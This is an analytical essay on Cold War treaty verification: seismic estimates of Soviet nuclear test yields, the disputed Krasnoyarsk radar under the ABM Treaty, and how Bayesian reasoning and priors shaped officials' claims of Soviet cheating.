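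Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, with the yield in kilotons and logarithms to base 10:

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log(yield)

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield)

Suppose stations around the world record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.0. The Semipalatinsk formula gives the logarithm of the yield as (6.0 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or 2.07, which corresponds to 117 kilotons. The Nevada formula gives (6.0 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or 2.57, which corresponds to 370 kilotons. The same signal can therefore indicate a test well below the treaty limit or one more than twice the limit, depending on the rock.

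Analysts had to subtract a correction from the magnitude of a Soviet test before applying the Nevada formula. A small error in the correction causes a large error in the estimated yield. Under the Semipalatinsk formula, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.08. The table shows the yields that the Nevada formula gives for this test after different corrections.

| Correction subtracted | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
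|---|---|
| 0 | about 470 kilotons |
| 0.20 | about 265 kilotons |
| 0.35 | about 170 kilotons |
| 0.40 | about 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | about 130 kilotons |

The government kept its own formula secret, so its estimates would not have matched these exactly, but any formula of this kind is just as sensitive to the correction.

### The correction of 1977

Soon after the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviets rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre's estimates needed a correction for geology. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating any Soviet test. Evernden and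 Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 and thought the evidence available in 1977 already pointed to at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk.

The panel's caution lowered the chance of missing a violation but greatly raised the chance of a false alarm. As the table shows, a correction of 0.2 would make a legal test at the limit look like one of 265 kilotons. An official who later saw such estimates without knowing how the panel had chosen the correction could have concluded in good faith that the Soviets were cheating.

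People who distrusted Moscow thought the correction too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* suggested that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid challenging the Soviets, so that tests of around 300 kilotons were "corrected" into compliance. American scientists had known of the problem since the mid-1960s, long before there was a Soviet violation to excuse, although the timing of the correction does look suspicious. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

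Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Surface waves travel along the Earth's outer layers and largely avoid the hot rock deep under Nevada. When Evernden and Marsh compared 33 Soviet explosions, the yields estimated from uncorrected P waves were three to four times as large as those estimated from surface waves. The speed at which P waves crossed the rock under each site also suggested a correction of about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. These methods have weaknesses too. For example, an explosion can release stress already stored in the rock, which distorts the surface waves. But the methods are unlikely to all be wrong by similar amounts.

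Evernden and Marsh also cite an argument by the seismologist Lynn Sykes that used evidence from outside seismology. American intelligence believed that several missiles the Soviets deployed in the mid-1970s carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. For five large Soviet tests before the limit, a correction of 0.2 gave yields of 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead, while a correction of 0.35 gave 400 to 500. This supports the larger correction but doesn't prove it, because it assumes that the Soviets tested these warheads at full power.

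### Did the Soviets exceed the limit?

Even with a better correction, the Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. This is expected if a country tests right up to the limit, because random errors will push the estimates for about half of its 150-kiloton tests above it. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit.

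The American tests served as a control. If the method of estimating yields produces about as many apparent violations from American tests as from Soviet ones, a few Soviet readings above the treaty limit are very weak evidence of cheating. Someone who still called a violation "likely" on that evidence must have thought so beforehand.

The one suspicious trend was that the largest magnitudes recorded from Soviet tests rose from about 5.8 just after the limit took effect to about 6.2 some years later. The Soviets might have been creeping past the limit to see whether anyone would object, or they might have begun well below it and then moved up to it. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, reported a finding that fits the second explanation. The Soviets tested nothing above 120 kilotons at Shagan River, the part of the site used for the largest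 tests, until June 1979. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for five of the largest later tests. They expected this excess to disappear as the seismology improved, and saw no technical advantage for the Soviets in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

It did shrink when Sykes combined P waves with a wave that travels through the Earth's crust, which gave much more precise yields. Only five Soviet tests between 1976 and mid-1988 had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, at 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170 kilotons. He judged all five consistent with compliance, though he could not exclude an excess of 10% or less. The method could detect a larger excess, since it put a Soviet test of July 1973, before the treaty, at 193 kilotons, clearly above 150.

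In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many of their older tests. The figures could have been false, as the Soviet physicians' account of Sverdlovsk had been, but this time outsiders could check. Sykes's formula, which was based on explosions elsewhere, agreed closely with the published yields for Shagan River. A later reanalysis, *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), also found a very good fit with figures that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

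### Resistance to a larger correction

The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had concluded internally that there was no evidence of Soviet cheating, and its director told Congress the same in 1985. Its opinion carried particular weight because it had good reason to want testing to continue and little reason to make a test limit look better than it was.

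In early 1986 the CIA adopted a larger correction, which reduced its yield estimates for large Soviet tests by about a fifth. Pentagon officials opposed the change. The smaller estimates weakened the charge of Soviet violations, but the administration's March 1987 report still called a number of Soviet tests a likely violation.

Administration witnesses now relied more on the uncertainty of the measurements than on the measurements themselves. Officials then described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, and Robert Barker, a senior Pentagon official, told two Senate committees in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a country planning to cheat cannot count on such an error. A 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring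 600 or more. If the errors were independent, two such tests would both measure 150 or below less than once in 1,600 attempts. Errors from a wrong correction for geology are not independent, because they shift every estimate the same way, but the correction applied to Soviet tests had made them look too big.

William Burns, by then director of the arms control agency, went further in June 1988. Asked to explain the finding, he told a House committee that the United States could not yet verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviets were complying, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". This treats a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of a violation. An imprecise instrument is equally imprecise whether or not the rival cheats, so its imprecision has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way.

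Van der Vink and Paine think the administration exaggerated the uncertainty to hold off a complete ban on nuclear tests, which it opposed. They favoured such a ban, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned for one. Van der Vink had also directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their paper and that study are not independent. But Frank Gaffney's account supports their view. Soon after leaving a senior Pentagon post, he wrote that some officials welcomed time spent on methods that were useless for monitoring a complete ban. The administration also rejected a 1987 proposal in Congress for 12 American seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. This evidence does not show that every official who made the charge was insincere, since official estimates had supported it for years.

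### The joint experiment of 1988

Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX, which required access to the test site. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismic methods could be about as accurate if the two countries calibrated their test sites.

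CORRTEX had its own sources of error. For a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the crushed end of the cable changed the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also couldn't measure secret tests, because somebody had to install the cable beforehand.

In 1988 the two governments agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would measure one explosion at the other's test site. Both explosions were planned to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the American explosion in August. Van der Vink and Paine, citing the Washington Post, report that CORRTEX measured it at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The State Department declared that the test had complied with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator said that the yield was clearly below the threshold. Under the headline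 "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'", the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured the yield at 140 kilotons.

The State Department was probably right, since a reading of 163 kilotons is well within the method's expected error for a test below 150. But officials excused an American reading above the limit as measurement error, while the administration treated Soviet readings above it as likely violations in its reports. Officials knew the planned yield of the American test, which gave them good reason for confidence in that case. They had no such knowledge of Soviet tests and relied instead on their view of Moscow.

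The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both governments kept the official results secret, but the New York Times reported that the American on-site measurement was 115 kilotons and the Soviet one 122. Sykes and a colleague found these figures consistent with their seismic formula for the site. The Soviets also handed over the yields of five earlier tests. The American government refused to publish them, although a Soviet official reportedly said Moscow had no objection.

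In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and told Congress only that past evidence suggested a number of tests above the limit. Meanwhile, the two governments had negotiated new rules that combined seismic and on-site measurement, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment's success for the treaty's ratification on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

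## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1990

Article VI of the ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of each country's territory and face outward, so that they would not help defend the interior, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A radar that can detect warheads thousands of kilometres away can also track them and guide interceptors to them. A radar on the border is much less useful for this, because the warheads soon pass over it and out of its view, and an attacker can destroy it early.

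The rule also guarded against surprise, because large radars take years to build. A country that already had them inland could leave the treaty and add interceptors before its rival had time to respond. In July 1988 Colin Powell, the national security adviser, told Reagan in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* that agency experts all considered the ban on such radars essential to the treaty for this reason.

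In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a radar near Abalakovo, a small town north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The Soviets had probably been building it for at least two years. Cloud and long nights had delayed its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* (1985). In February 1985 the Reagan administration dropped the words "almost certainly" from its finding that the radar was a violation.

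### What the photographs showed

In *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), the US government's National Photographic Interpretation Center described a radar with two buildings 840 metres apart, one to transmit and the other to receive the echoes. The receiver was 95 metres long and would be about 86 metres high when finished. The site was about 760 kilometres north of the nearest border, and its antennas faced northeast, at a bearing of 40°, across the whole of eastern Siberia.

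The interpreters compared the new radar with others of the same design, which they took to be early-warning radars. They paid particular attention to how far the antennas leaned back. An antenna that leans back 20° points 20° above the horizon. The Abalakovo antennas leaned back 20°, like those of every similar radar they could measure. Older Soviet warning radars had the same tilt and could track warheads from the horizon to about 65° above it. The radars that managed Moscow's missile defence leaned back 25°, and the four faces of a new radar for guiding its interceptors leaned back 30°.

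The interpreters concluded that the radar was for early warning and that it closed a gap in Soviet coverage to the northeast. The comparison is strong evidence that the Soviets were building another radar of a familiar type. It is weaker evidence of what that type was for, since critics who suspected that this radar had a role in missile defence often suspected the same of the others. A 5° difference in tilt from a handful of radars around Moscow could not settle the type's purpose.

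### Three explanations

A radar this large was legal at this site if it was for tracking objects in space or monitoring compliance with the treaty, but not if it was for early warning or a national missile defence.

The Soviets chose the explanation that would make the radar legal. In *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a Washington Times article based on a leaked secret report, Gertz (1985) reported that Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and refused to halt construction. Starodubov said the radar would track manned Soviet spacecraft and help check that both countries were meeting their obligations in space.

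American officials thought the Krasnoyarsk radar was an early-warning radar in the wrong place. Some, especially in the Pentagon, suspected it was also meant for "battle management", which involves tracking incoming warheads, directing interceptors towards them and assessing which have been destroyed. The table compares the radar's features with those expected under each explanation.

| Feature | Space tracking | Early warning | Battle management |
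|---|---|---|---|
| 760 km inland | No clear advantage | Loses about six minutes of warning | Close to missile bases it might defend |
| Faces northeast | Sees few useful satellites | Closes the last gap in coverage | Poor direction for tracking American ICBMs, according to the CIA |
| 20° tilt | Too low to cover most of the sky | Same as other warning radars | Moscow's defence radars leaned 25° or 30° |
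| Wavelength of 1.5–2 m | Same as older space-tracking radars | Same as other warning radars | Moscow's defence radars used 0.1 m or less |
| Large, fixed and exposed | Hardly matters | Needs to work only until the attack arrives | A serious weakness |

Of the proposed purposes for the radar, space tracking fits the evidence worst. The Soviet radars that American analysts believed were for tracking satellites had antennas at 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, which together covered the sky. The analysts calculated that the new radar could not watch Soviet spacecraft enter orbit or land. It would also miss the first orbit of any satellite launched from Vandenberg, the American base in California. These points appear in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, instructions that Reagan approved for American negotiators in 1988. The Soviets had replied that the radar's electrical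 axis would point higher than its antenna. A phased array can do this, but that does not explain why a radar meant to look upwards would be built with its antenna facing the horizon.

Starodubov's claim probably had some basis. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that the first Soviet warning radars were adapted from space-tracking ones, and that a 1972 plan called for the whole network to track objects in space as well. The Krasnoyarsk radar would presumably have done some space tracking too. But if that were enough to exempt a warning radar from Article VI, the article would have restricted almost nothing.

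The radar's wavelength is strong evidence against a battle-management role. The width of a radar beam at the target is roughly the distance multiplied by the wavelength and divided by the antenna's width. Podvig gives the width of this type's receiving antenna as 80 metres. At a distance of 1,000 kilometres, its beam would be about 19 to 25 kilometres wide, whereas a wavelength of 0.1 metres would produce a beam little more than one kilometre wide. A radar can locate a single target more precisely than this, but long waves make it harder to separate warheads flying close together. Long waves are also disrupted more by the electrically charged air that nuclear explosions leave behind, so the radar might fail just when it was needed to guide interceptors.

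A classified 1984 CIA report made a similar case, concluding that the Krasnoyarsk radar was not for missile defence, according to the Boston Globe article *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* (Kaplan, 1985). The report cited the radar's direction, its vulnerable frequency and its single face, whereas Soviet missile-defence radars had four.

The inland site is the best evidence for the hostile explanation. Twenty senators, including Bob Dole and John McCain, wrote to Reagan in 1988 that the Soviets had given up at least six minutes of warning by building the radar near missile bases instead of on the coast. A government interested only in warning would have wanted those minutes. Gertz reported that the secret American document ruled out early warning as the radar's purpose for that reason, although the same document described the radar as filling "the last remaining gap" in Soviet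 coverage against incoming missiles.

American intelligence officials gave Kaplan a more mundane reason for the location. A site closer to the coast would have put the radar on the frozen tundra of eastern Siberia, where it would have been very difficult to maintain and supply. This explanation does not look invented to save a theory, since anyone asked before July 1983 about building a huge radar in northeastern Siberia would have mentioned frozen ground and distance from transport. It also did not excuse the Soviets, because the treaty made no exception for expensive sites.

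The senators also pointed to the radar's power, which they estimated at about ten times that of each radar in a national missile defence the United States had planned in 1969. But warning radars also need high power to detect objects at long range. The State Department itself dismissed Soviet complaints about the power of American warning radars, because the treaty exempted legitimate warning radars from its power limit.

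### The argument over missile defence

Few people outside the Soviet government defended the radar's legality. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, New York Times, 1986) reported that many experts critical of Reagan's arms control policies agreed that the radar violated the treaty. The Arms Control Association also agreed. In 1987 the House voted unanimously, and the Senate overwhelmingly, that the radar was a violation.

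Once they had rejected space tracking as the radar's purpose, Americans who disagreed about Soviet aims could still agree that the radar violated the treaty, because both remaining purposes were illegal. Their views of Soviet aims had much more influence on what they thought the radar was for.

Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense and a leading opponent of the arms agreements, said that such radars "constitute the foundation for any system of territorial defense". The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* had raised the same possibility soon after the radar's discovery. Perle's argument did not depend on the radar being ideal for the purpose. If a national defence needed large radars and they took the longest to build, a country secretly preparing such a defence would start on them before the interceptors. The absence of interceptors in 1985 was therefore only weak evidence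 against Perle.

CIA officials were more cautious. Lawrence Gershwin, the national intelligence officer for strategic programmes, told a Senate hearing in June 1985 that the radar could provide early warning, or pass tracking data to other radars that would direct interceptors. He said this did not necessarily mean the Soviets intended to have a nationwide defence. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, later told Senator William Proxmire in writing that analysts disagreed about how suitable the radar was for battle management. Radars like this were large, fixed and vulnerable to direct attack, and nuclear explosions might degrade their performance. Gates questioned the value of a missile defence that depended on a few such installations, but said the CIA remained concerned about the Soviet potential to build one.

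The radar's vulnerability is weaker evidence than its wavelength that it was not meant for missile defence. Moscow's missile defence also depended on large fixed radars, and the Soviets built it anyway. Gates's point shows that a defence based on the Krasnoyarsk radar might have worked badly, but governments sometimes pay for ineffective defences.

The intelligence agencies had disagreed about Soviet missile defence before they knew about the radar. The CIA's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1982), an estimate completed nine months before the discovery, put the chance that the Soviets would abandon the treaty and exceed its limits during the 1980s at about 10 to 30%. Army intelligence thought it was 10% or less. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the estimate might be too low but gave no figure. The State Department's intelligence bureau believed the Soviets could not deploy a defence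 that made a significant difference before 1990.

An analyst who initially gave a Soviet breakout a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4 to think it more likely than not. One who began at 10% would have needed a ratio above 9. The radar was probably not strong enough evidence to reach either ratio. The Soviet Union would have wanted to cover the northeast whether it was preparing a national defence or only completing its warning network. The inland location could raise the ratio, but not by much if cost and frozen ground explained it almost as well as a planned breakout did.

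A later government estimate supports this. In August 1987 the arms control agency circulated draft answers to questions from Jesse Helms, a Republican senator. The draft, *Response to Senator Helms' Soviet ABM Compliance Questions* (Staples 1987), put the chance of a widespread Soviet deployment in the late 1980s or early 1990s at roughly 10%. The 1982 estimate addressed a slightly different question, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but four years of watching the radar had evidently not caused much alarm. The draft also rejected Helms's premise that the government had determined that the radars were for battle management.

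The administration's public 1987 report on noncompliance stated that the radar and other activities raised concern that the Soviets "may be preparing" a defence of their national territory. A 10% chance is enough to justify the word "may", but readers could not have guessed from the report that officials considered this unlikely. In 1986, the Pentagon's own annual booklet, *Soviet Military Power*, had described the radar as closing the final gap in early-warning coverage.

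The question had become politically useful because Soviet work on missile defence was one of the main arguments for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against missiles. Reagan had announced SDI in March 1983, four months before the radar's discovery. In October 1986, Gershwin complained to the director of the CIA in *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense* (Gershwin 1986) that Reagan had just given a speech justifying SDI with little more than the Krasnoyarsk radar. Gershwin wanted the White House to use the much larger body of evidence it had already declassified. He also worried that people might accuse him and Gates of politicising intelligence if they gave another public briefing. His advice was consistent with what he had told the Senate, since he thought the Soviet programme was serious but did not think the radar proved it.

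### A missile defence built out of fear

One could accept the battle-management explanation without concluding that the Soviets were planning to attack. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* (1985), the physicist Michael Lewis agreed that the radar was a deliberate violation and that the space-tracking explanation was false. He also thought it might be the first part of a defence for Soviet missile bases, but suggested that the Soviets wanted it because they feared an American first strike.

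Lewis pointed out that the Soviets kept about 75% of their strategic arsenal on land-based missiles and had only 10 to 15% of their missile submarines at sea at any time. If they lost all the land-based missiles, they might be left with 150 to 250 warheads out of about 8,000, plus up to 300 more if much of the bomber force survived. The United States was about to deploy an accurate new submarine missile, the Trident D-5. Lewis calculated that, on optimistic assumptions, the D-5 and existing American missiles could together destroy more than 95% of Soviet land-based missiles.

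He separates the radar's purpose from its owner's aims. In the deterrence model, a country that builds defenses for its missiles is preparing to strike first and survive the weakened reply, while in the spiral model it is trying to keep enough missiles to retaliate. Satellite images of the radar would look the same in either case. An early-warning radar is harder to interpret as hostile, but it would also help an aggressor who expects retaliation.

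An administration specialist told the Los Angeles Times in 1985 that the only explanation for the radar was that the treaty had "low priority" for the Russians, since they could have complied at somewhat higher cost. This inference is more modest than Perle's and requires no theory about Soviet war plans. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, meanwhile acknowledged that Soviet noncompliance had not yet harmed American security.

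Lewis also imagined that the Soviets might stop work a few months before completion and use the radar as a bargaining chip. They did later stop work and try to bargain with it, but this does not mean they had built it for that purpose.

### Katayev's memo and the visit of 1987

By mid-1986, CIA analysts had an explanation for the radar that later evidence would support. The subtitle of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) says the radar closed the final gap in early warning coverage against ballistic missiles. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, a collection of Soviet documents with commentary, reports that the study attributed the inland site to nearby transport and a wish to save money. The government did not declassify the study until 2000, so it did not help settle the public argument.

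Vitaly Katayev, a senior member of the Soviet Communist Party's defence staff, reached the same conclusion that December. Gates had repeated the charge in a speech in San Francisco, and Katayev went through the speech point by point for his superiors. Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inland. He explained that it faced that way to cover possible missiles from the northeast. He also noted that Moscow had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for monitoring space.

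The memo is much better evidence than anything Starodubov said in the commission, because Katayev was not writing for foreigners and gained nothing by inventing a violation. He might not have known about a secret missile-defence role, but his job was to know about such programmes.

In early September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took three members of Congress to see the radar, along with staff, an American scientist and journalists. They took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video, and nobody tried to stop them. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* reported that the visitors thought the construction was shoddy. They could learn little about the electronics because the buildings were still empty shells.

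The visit was surprising because the party leadership had rejected a similar proposal from Velikhov in February. He had wanted to show Americans the Sary-Shagan test range, where the Pentagon claimed the Soviets had lasers capable of attacking satellites. Party staff objected that visitors would see how old the equipment was. When Americans visited two years later, the physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers comparable to industrial ones on sale in the West. American analysts often took Soviet secrecy as a sign of a hidden weapon, as they had at Sverdlovsk, but at Sary-Shagan the Soviets were hiding how limited their equipment was.

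On 23 October 1987, Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that the Soviet Union would stop work on the radar for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept nothing short of dismantling it.

The Soviet leadership was not yet ready for that. On 21 November six senior officials, including the defence minister, the head of the KGB and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a paper on how to handle the American charges. The paper, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), proposed a longer halt if the Americans stopped work on a radar in England. As a last resort, it proposed dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not to leave the treaty for ten years.

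The officials also said the charge that the Soviet Union was laying the foundation for a national missile defence was biased and untrue. Their denial is stronger evidence than a public one, even though it comes from a paper about negotiating tactics, because they were writing for the Central Committee and at least some of them would have known about any such defence. They were less candid than Katayev about the radar itself, repeating the American accusation without admitting or clearly denying it.

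### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet Union made a counter-charge about American early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Both sites were older than the treaty, but the United States was replacing their original equipment with large phased-array radars, and the one at Thule was working by November 1987. Moscow argued that Article VI allowed new warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, and neither Greenland nor England belonged to the United States.

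Nobody disputed what the Americans were building, so the ambiguity was semantic. The State Department argued in its instructions that Article VI restricted only radars deployed "in the future", whereas the two sites already existed in 1972, and that nothing in the treaty prohibited modernising them. On this reading, the treaty protected the sites as well as the original equipment, and replacing a radar did not count as deploying one. The department acknowledged that the treaty did not explicitly permit such modernisation, but argued that it did not need to.

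The Soviets had a reasonable textual case, because in ordinary speech a new phased-array radar is a new radar even if an old one stood on the same spot. The Americans had the better argument about the rule's purpose, because a radar in Greenland or England is badly placed to guide interceptors defending the American interior. An impartial judge could have decided either way. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a much clearer case, since it was on a new site, far from any border, and pointed across Soviet territory.

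The Soviets also had doubts about newer American warning radars on the U.S. coasts. Each covered 240°, 60° more than a half-circle, and the State Department expected the Soviets to ask whether such a radar was still "oriented outward". Its answer was that the wider coverage reduced the number of sites the country needed. This was also an argument about economy, but the American radars at least stood where the treaty required.

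Moscow wanted to trade one set of complaints for the other, and Washington refused. The Soviet complaints may still have been sincere. In January 1991 a Moscow newspaper printed readers' letters about the demolition at Krasnoyarsk, which FBIS translated in *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991). One reader considered the radars in Greenland and Britain violations too and thought Soviet politicians had expected the Americans to dismantle or mothball theirs in return.

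### From "material breach" to demolition

In July 1988 Reagan's advisers debated whether to declare the radar a "material breach" of the ABM Treaty, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The declaration would have given the United States the right to suspend some or all of the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988) reported that the agencies favoured the declaration by three to two.

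The two camps agreed that the radar was illegal and disagreed mainly about the consequences of saying so more strongly. Supporters of the declaration asked how any future president could act on a less obvious violation if Reagan did nothing about this one. Opponents replied that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, so a declaration without further action would look weak. It might also suggest that the administration was using the radar as an excuse to leave the treaty, and so provoke Congress into restricting SDI. Reagan's instructions for the treaty review that summer were a compromise. American negotiators were to warn that the United States would have to consider the declaration if the Soviets did not agree to dismantle the radar. There would also be no new treaty on strategic weapons until they did.

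The Soviets next tried to save part of the site. In New York that September, the diplomat Viktor Karpov told William Burns of the American arms control agency that his government had spent perhaps a billion roubles on the radar and wanted to recover what it could. The State Department's *Burns-Karpov Conversation, 27 September 1988* (1988) records Karpov's offer to remove only the transmitting antenna and use the receiver for space research. Burns wanted both buildings destroyed. He argued that restoring the radar should take at least as long as building a new one, the test the two governments had adopted for old submarine launchers in 1974.

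Karpov readily acknowledged that the decision to build the radar dated from Brezhnev's time. This made a concession easier, since Gorbachev could blame a dead predecessor. Americans who treated the radar in 1988 as evidence of Gorbachev's intentions were partly judging him by a decision made before he came to power, although he had kept the work going for more than two years.

In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that the Soviet Union would take down the radar without conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that on 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had openly violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 paper, which already discussed giving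 up the radar's equipment. Katayev's memo shows that people working for the leadership knew of the violation even earlier.

Demolition began in the spring of 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*. In letters published the following January, some readers were appalled at the waste and proposed turning the site into homes for people from the Chernobyl area, a new capital for Siberia or a centre for studying UFOs.

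### What the radar was for

According to Podvig's history, the radar was part of a plan that the Soviet government approved in September 1979, three months after Brezhnev signed SALT II. The plan called for a series of radars of one design to extend and modernise the early-warning network, and the one near Krasnoyarsk was to cover the northeast. This account agrees with the CIA's study, Katayev's memo and the 1984 measurements. The Soviets never built the nationwide missile defence that the radar would have supported if it had been meant for battle management.

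Perle's supporters could answer that American pressure stopped the radar before the Soviets could build the rest of a larger missile defence, and that the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards. They could add that Soviet planners did not separate warning from missile defence as neatly as the treaty did. Podvig thinks the earliest Soviet warning radars probably served mainly to alert Moscow's missile defence, and the later network included the Moscow system's radars. The Krasnoyarsk radar might well have passed data to a larger defence if one had existed, and Gershwin had already told the Senate that it could. But none of the Soviet documents supports the further claim that the government built it for that purpose.

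The gap was also less dangerous than the Soviets' efforts to close it suggest. Podvig notes that the only American missiles able to exploit it were Trident I missiles on submarines in the Pacific, which were not suited to destroying Soviet missiles in a first strike. The Soviets had therefore broken a central rule of the treaty, and lied about it for six years, for a modest improvement in warning. That is poor evidence of a plan to fight and win a nuclear war, but it supports the view of the official who thought the treaty had a low priority in Moscow.

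After the ABM Treaty ended in 2002, Russia could put its early-warning radars anywhere, and it chose the same district again. *Voronezh-DM radar in Yeniseysk* (2014) identified a nearly finished radar on satellite images, roughly 60 kilometres from the old site. The radar entered service in December 2017. Russia still chose to build inland when it had no treaty to evade, which makes it more likely that the Soviets had chosen the area for its convenience.

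## Whether the readers reasoned soundly or were biased

Richard Perle was probably wrong about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the analysts who suspected Compound 19 of weapons work were right. These outcomes don't show how well they reasoned, because sound reasoning from incomplete evidence can lead to a false conclusion, and poor reasoning can lead to a true one. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, when Winston Churchill recognised the danger from Hitler and the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, was slow to do so. Jervis found that both men fitted each German move into the view they already held. Churchill's view happened to be correct, but he was no more open-minded than Chamberlain.

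To find out whether someone was biased, one has to look at how that person got from the evidence to the conclusion.

### How better monitoring can leave more doubt

O'Neill makes the strongest case that the disagreement was rational. He argues that different priors justify different conclusions, and he shows that the prior should depend on how good the monitoring is, because a rival that expects to get caught is less likely to cheat.

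In O'Neill's model, the rival knows how much it would gain from undetected cheating and decides whether to cheat. The observer knows only the probability of each possible gain. It decides how much evidence it will require, examines what its monitoring system has found, and either accuses the rival or keeps quiet. O'Neill then looks for a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change even if it knew the other's.

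He describes the monitoring system with a curve. For each amount of evidence the observer might require before making an accusation, the curve plots the chance of accusing a cheating rival (a hit) against the chance of accusing a complying one (a false alarm). It runs from the bottom left, where the observer never accuses and both chances are zero, to the top right, where the observer always accuses and both are 100%. If the system is worthless, the curve is a straight diagonal line between these corners. The better the system, the further the curve bends towards the top left. The slope at any point is the likelihood ratio of evidence just strong enough to trigger an accusation.

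The observer should choose a point on the curve based on its prior and the harm it expects from each kind of mistake, but neither of these changes the curve itself.

O'Neill's main example compares two indicators that can signal only "guilty" or "innocent".

| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "guilty" signal if the rival cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of a "guilty" signal if the rival complies | 20% | 10% |
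| Likelihood ratio of a "guilty" signal | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Chance that the rival cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of cheating after a "guilty" signal | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of cheating after an "innocent" signal | 50% | 3% |

With the original indicator, the prior odds of cheating are 0.53 to 0.47, or about 1.14. A "guilty" signal multiplies them by 1.5, which gives odds of 1.71, or a 63% probability of cheating. With the improved indicator, the prior odds are only about 0.13, and a "guilty" signal multiplies them by 7.6, which gives odds of about 1, or 50%. The observer ends up less certain of cheating despite the stronger evidence, because cheating was so unlikely to begin with.

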